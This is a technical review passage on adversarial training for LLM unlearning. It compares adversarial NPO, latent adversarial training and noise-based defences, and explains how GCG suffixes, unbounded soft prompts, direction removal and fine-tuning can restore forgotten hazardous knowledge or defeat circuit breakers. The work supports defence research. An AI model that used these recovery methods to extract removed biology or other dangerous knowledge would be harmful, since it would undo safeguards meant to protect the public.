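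## Unlearning trained to withstand optimized inputs

A developer can also use adversarial training, which alternates between two steps. First, the developer searches, as an attacker would, for a change to the input or the activations that brings the forgotten answer back. Then the developer updates the weights so that the answer stays improbable despite that change. The technique comes from work on image classifiers, and two groups applied it to unlearning in the summer of 2024.

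### Two nested optimizations

Split the model at some layer, so that f turns a text x into activations and g turns those activations into an output. Let L be the negative log-probability of the forgotten answer y. Yuan and colleagues set up the training problem as

max over θ of the average over the forget set of [ min over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ κ

where θ stands for the weights of both parts. The inner minimization finds the perturbation δ that makes the forgotten answer most probable. The outer maximization changes the weights so that the loss stays high even then. The constant κ limits the length of δ.

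In practice, training solves both problems only approximately. For each batch, it takes a few gradient steps on δ with the weights frozen, then updates the weights with δ frozen. The usual way to enforce the limit is projected gradient descent, which shrinks δ back to length κ whenever a step makes it longer. For example, if κ is 2 and a step brings δ to length 2.5, δ is multiplied by 0.8.

One soft token can make a frozen model output 150 random characters, so an inner step with no limit on its perturbation could presumably produce any forgotten answer, whether or not the weights still held it. Training against such perturbations would work against the model's general ability to turn vectors into text. If the limit is very small, the inner step restores nothing and the method is ordinary unlearning.

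The perturbation could also be a string of real tokens, but finding one for every batch takes too much compute. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches on models trained to refuse harmful requests. Training against GCG suffixes took 6,558 times as many passes through the model as plain refusal training, while training against perturbed embeddings and activations took 9 times as many. Yuan and colleagues add that every adversarial prompt works by changing activations, so a model that resists changes to its activations should resist prompts nobody has tried. This holds only for prompts that change activations in ways similar to the perturbations used in training.

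### Adversarial NPO

Yuan and colleagues perturbed the activations at layer 4, using six inner steps per batch, and combined this with gradient ascent and with NPO. The table gives ROUGE-L recall on RWKU for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, listing the result of ordinary training before that of adversarial training. "Related knowledge" means facts closely related to the forgotten person that the model should keep.

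| Unlearning method | Forgotten knowledge | Related knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.9 | 87.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 → 57.2 | 79.8 → 74.0 |
| NPO | 40.3 → 15.5 | 75.1 → 63.3 |
| NPO with gradient difference | 46.3 → 21.4 | 76.5 → 70.5 |
| NPO with KL | 45.4 → 19.5 | 77.6 → 69.4 |

Adversarial NPO removes much more of the targeted knowledge than ordinary NPO, but it also removes more related knowledge. With the KL loss, ordinary NPO lowered scores by 31.5 points on the targeted knowledge and 10.0 on related knowledge, while adversarial NPO lowered them by 57.4 and 18.2. The ratio of targeted to related loss is about 3.2 in both cases. Adversarial training raised this ratio from 2.8 to 3.2 with gradient difference and lowered it from 2.9 to 2.5 with no retain loss. Some of the benefit may therefore come simply from unlearning harder, which a longer run of ordinary NPO could help test.

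Yuan and colleagues report almost no side effects on general abilities. That is a fair description of the NPO results, but on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, adding adversarial training to gradient ascent lowered a factual knowledge score from 48.7 to 28.8. The original model scored 61.2.

The defence roughly halved the gains from the Dynamic Unlearning Attack's suffixes, and the defended models also started from a lower score. If the largest gain of 15.25 points was halved too, the attacked score would be about 23, compared with 55 for ordinary NPO. Suffixes optimized on the original model, which had worked well against ordinary NPO, had little effect on the defended models. These results come from the easiest setting for the attacker, whose search used the test questions and their answers.

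Two experiments on the design, each on a single unlearned model, are harder to reconcile with the theory. In the first, perturbing early layers worked best, but perturbing the embeddings did not help. Yuan and colleagues explain that this alters the whole prompt, whereas an attacker only adds a suffix. In the second, even a random perturbation with no inner steps made the model forget more, while too many inner steps made it forget less. If the benefit came from solving the inner problem well, more steps should have helped. However, these scores are for models that were not under attack, so they don't show which setting resists suffixes best.

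### Latent adversarial training on Harry Potter and WMDP

Sheshadri and colleagues pair each prompt with an unwanted text and a wanted one. The inner step finds a perturbation that makes the unwanted text more probable, and the outer step trains the model to produce the wanted text under that perturbation. They usually perturb four evenly spaced layers, only at the prompt's positions, with a separate limit on the perturbation's size at each layer.

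For Harry Potter, they started from Eldan and Russinovich's method and added a penalty for predicting the books' original text. In the inner step, they tried to restore that text. The table shows the familiarity score from *Who's Harry Potter?* for questions in Spanish and for prompts that include a jailbreak (a handwritten attempt to get around the training), a summary of the books or an excerpt from them.

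| Test | Original Llama-2 | Eldan and Russinovich's method | With the penalty | With the penalty and adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.683 | 0.040 | 0.038 | 0.012 |
| Jailbreak | 0.463 | 0.059 | 0.066 | 0.034 |
| Summary | 0.575 | 0.071 | 0.116 | 0.039 |
| Excerpt | 0.705 | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.028 |

Adversarial training gives the lowest score on every test and lowers MMLU by a further 1.7 points. But the undefended method already scores at most 0.071, so there was little measured knowledge left to remove. However, *Soft Prompt Threats* extracted the names of Harry's godfather and his two best friends from a model made the same way. Sheshadri and colleagues ran no optimized attack on their Harry Potter models, so it is unknown whether adversarial training would have stopped those leaks.

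The WMDP experiments used Zephyr-7B and tested the defence by fine-tuning. The attack trains the model repeatedly on two documents from the forget set for up to 20 steps and keeps the best score. After this attack, a model unlearned with a form of gradient ascent scored 63.0% on biology, slightly above the original model's 62.5%. With adversarial training, it scored 55.4%. RMU scored 50.3% without adversarial training and 43.0% with it, but each figure comes from three runs, with standard errors of 5.8 and 7.4 points, so the difference could easily be chance. Adversarial training also lowered RMU's scores by 1.2 points on MMLU and 2.1 on AGIEval, a collection of exam questions.

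Across both subjects and both methods, fine-tuning on the two documents closed an average of 74.7% of the gap to the original model without the defence and 59.9% with it. Sheshadri and colleagues hypothesize that latent adversarial training removes the circuitry behind unwanted behaviour, and say their results support this but don't confirm it. The fine-tuning results are evidence against complete removal, since two documents can hardly teach a model most of what it lost.

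Sheshadri and colleagues ran GCG on their refusal models. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the attack succeeded 19.7% of the time before any extra training, 3.9% after refusal training, and 0.9% after refusal training with perturbed embeddings and activations. These results are encouraging, but they do not show how well an unlearned model would resist GCG.

Later defences apply the same idea to the weights. TAR, which Che and colleagues tested, replaces the inner perturbation with simulated fine-tuning. According to Dang and colleagues, Fan and colleagues (2025) make unlearning resist relearning by using sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that looks for weights where small changes do little harm. Dang and colleagues also list dual-space smoothness, a 2026 method by Yan and colleagues, among the attempts to prevent recovery. However, a model that resists fine-tuning may still be vulnerable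 to an optimized prompt.

### Random noise and Adaptive RMU

Dang and colleagues use random noise, with no inner search, because they had a different problem in mind. Unlearned models often fail on harmless questions that happen to contain a word from the forget set. When Dang and colleagues replaced one wrong option in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", the accuracy of a model unlearned with Adaptive RMU fell from 56.7% to 43.3%. Their method, Random Noise Augmentation, changes only the retain loss, which for RMU becomes

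mean over retain-set tokens of ‖h(t) − (h₀(t) + δ)‖²

where δ is fresh Gaussian noise. It raised accuracy on the altered questions to 56.6%.

Averaged over the noise, this loss equals RMU's usual retain loss plus a constant, because δ has a mean of zero and does not depend on h. The noise therefore only makes individual training steps more erratic for RMU and its variants. For NPO, the noise passes through the later layers before the loss is computed, so it can change what the model learns on average. Training does not search for perturbations that restore forgotten answers in either case, so there is little reason to expect protection from an attacker who searches for them.

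Adaptive RMU was not designed against prefix attacks either. It replaces RMU's fixed target c·u with

β · ‖h₀(x)‖ · u

so that the target is always β times as long as the original activation. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* introduced it to make RMU effective at deeper layers. Dang and colleagues set β to 3.

The table shows their biology results for Zephyr-7B as percentages, first without the noise and then with it. They built both attacks from the biology forget set. The random steering vector method adds a random vector to the original activations. MSE is a retain loss based on squared differences in log-probabilities.

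| Method | No attack | Enhanced GCG | Direction removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.0 → 30.5 | 30.9 → 42.8 | 64.0 → 59.4 |
| Adaptive RMU | 29.4 → 31.3 | 43.9 → 34.6 | 64.8 → 58.8 |
| Random steering vector | 27.8 → 31.3 | 37.0 → 37.6 | 61.9 → 59.8 |
| NPO with KL | 28.8 → 29.6 | 32.2 → 49.7 | 62.4 → 61.7 |
| NPO with MSE | 27.0 → 30.6 | 52.9 → 32.4 | 61.0 → 59.7 |

For Adaptive RMU, the noise lowered accuracy under enhanced GCG by nine points. It also lowered biology accuracy from 41.3% to 34.2% when the prefix came from the cybersecurity forget set. But it made no difference for the random steering vector, and it made the attack much more successful against RMU and against NPO with KL. Dang and colleagues conclude that the noise has no consistent effect on resistance to recovery. The noise also made the models relearn faster when fine-tuned.

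Most of these swings probably reflect how well each prefix search happened to go, because direction removal reached at least 58.8% on every model in the table, with or without noise. Ren and colleagues classify RMU as a method that only suppresses knowledge and NPO as one meant to remove it, yet direction removal restored both to about the same level. The defended Adaptive RMU model's 34.6% under enhanced GCG looks strong only if that is the only attack considered.

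Without noise, Adaptive RMU was easier to attack with a prefix than RMU was. This may be because Adaptive RMU's target scales with the length of the original activation, so swapping a token can still change the activation at the unlearned layer and guide the search. The difference could also be due to chance.

### Attacks outside the size limit

An attacker does not have to respect the limit that the developer chose. For any larger limit K,

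min over ‖δ‖ ≤ K of L ≤ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ κ of L

because the larger region contains the smaller one. Training raises the right-hand side, and the left-hand side may stay as low as before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that moving an activation by 1 unit restores an answer, and that training with a limit of 2 increases this distance to 2.5. Every perturbation allowed in training now fails, but one of length 3 still works. Unrestricted soft tokens can grow far longer than ordinary embeddings, so an attacker has plenty of room.

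Soft prompts also add new positions to the text, which later tokens can draw on at every layer, while Sheshadri and colleagues perturb only the positions of the existing prompt. A soft prompt placed after the question can't change the activations at the question's own positions, so their training doesn't cover the changes this attack makes.

The attacker can also search for longer than the defender did in training. Yuan and colleagues trained with six inner steps, whereas the attack in *Soft Prompt Threats* used 100 and Chen and colleagues' attack used up to 3,000 at each length. Training against a short search may again produce gradient masking, where that search fails but a longer one, or one with a different loss, still finds the answer.

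The measured robustness of circuit breakers, the representation rerouting defence that Che and colleagues also tested, has depended heavily on the choice of attack. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) tested two refusal models with an embedding-space attack that aimed for an affirmative reply, which succeeded 15.7% of the time on one and 9.6% on the other. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) made three simple changes to the attack, which then succeeded 100% of the time on both. The original attack was very sensitive to its learning rate, so the new version used the gradient descent from *Soft Prompt Threats*. It also scored several generated replies per attack instead of one.

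The new attack also reached 100% on three models without circuit breakers, so by this measure the defence gave no protection. With every score at 100%, the results don't show whether circuit breakers slowed the attack or increased the compute it needed. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* also calls embedding-space attacks unrealistically strong for judging proprietary models, and recommends them as a sanity check.

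A comparable test of adversarial NPO would optimize soft prompts with no size limit to elicit an affirmative opening, using several step sizes and starting points. It would also include an enhanced GCG prefix fitted to the original model's activations. Yuan and colleagues report results only for their own suffix attack on the defended models.
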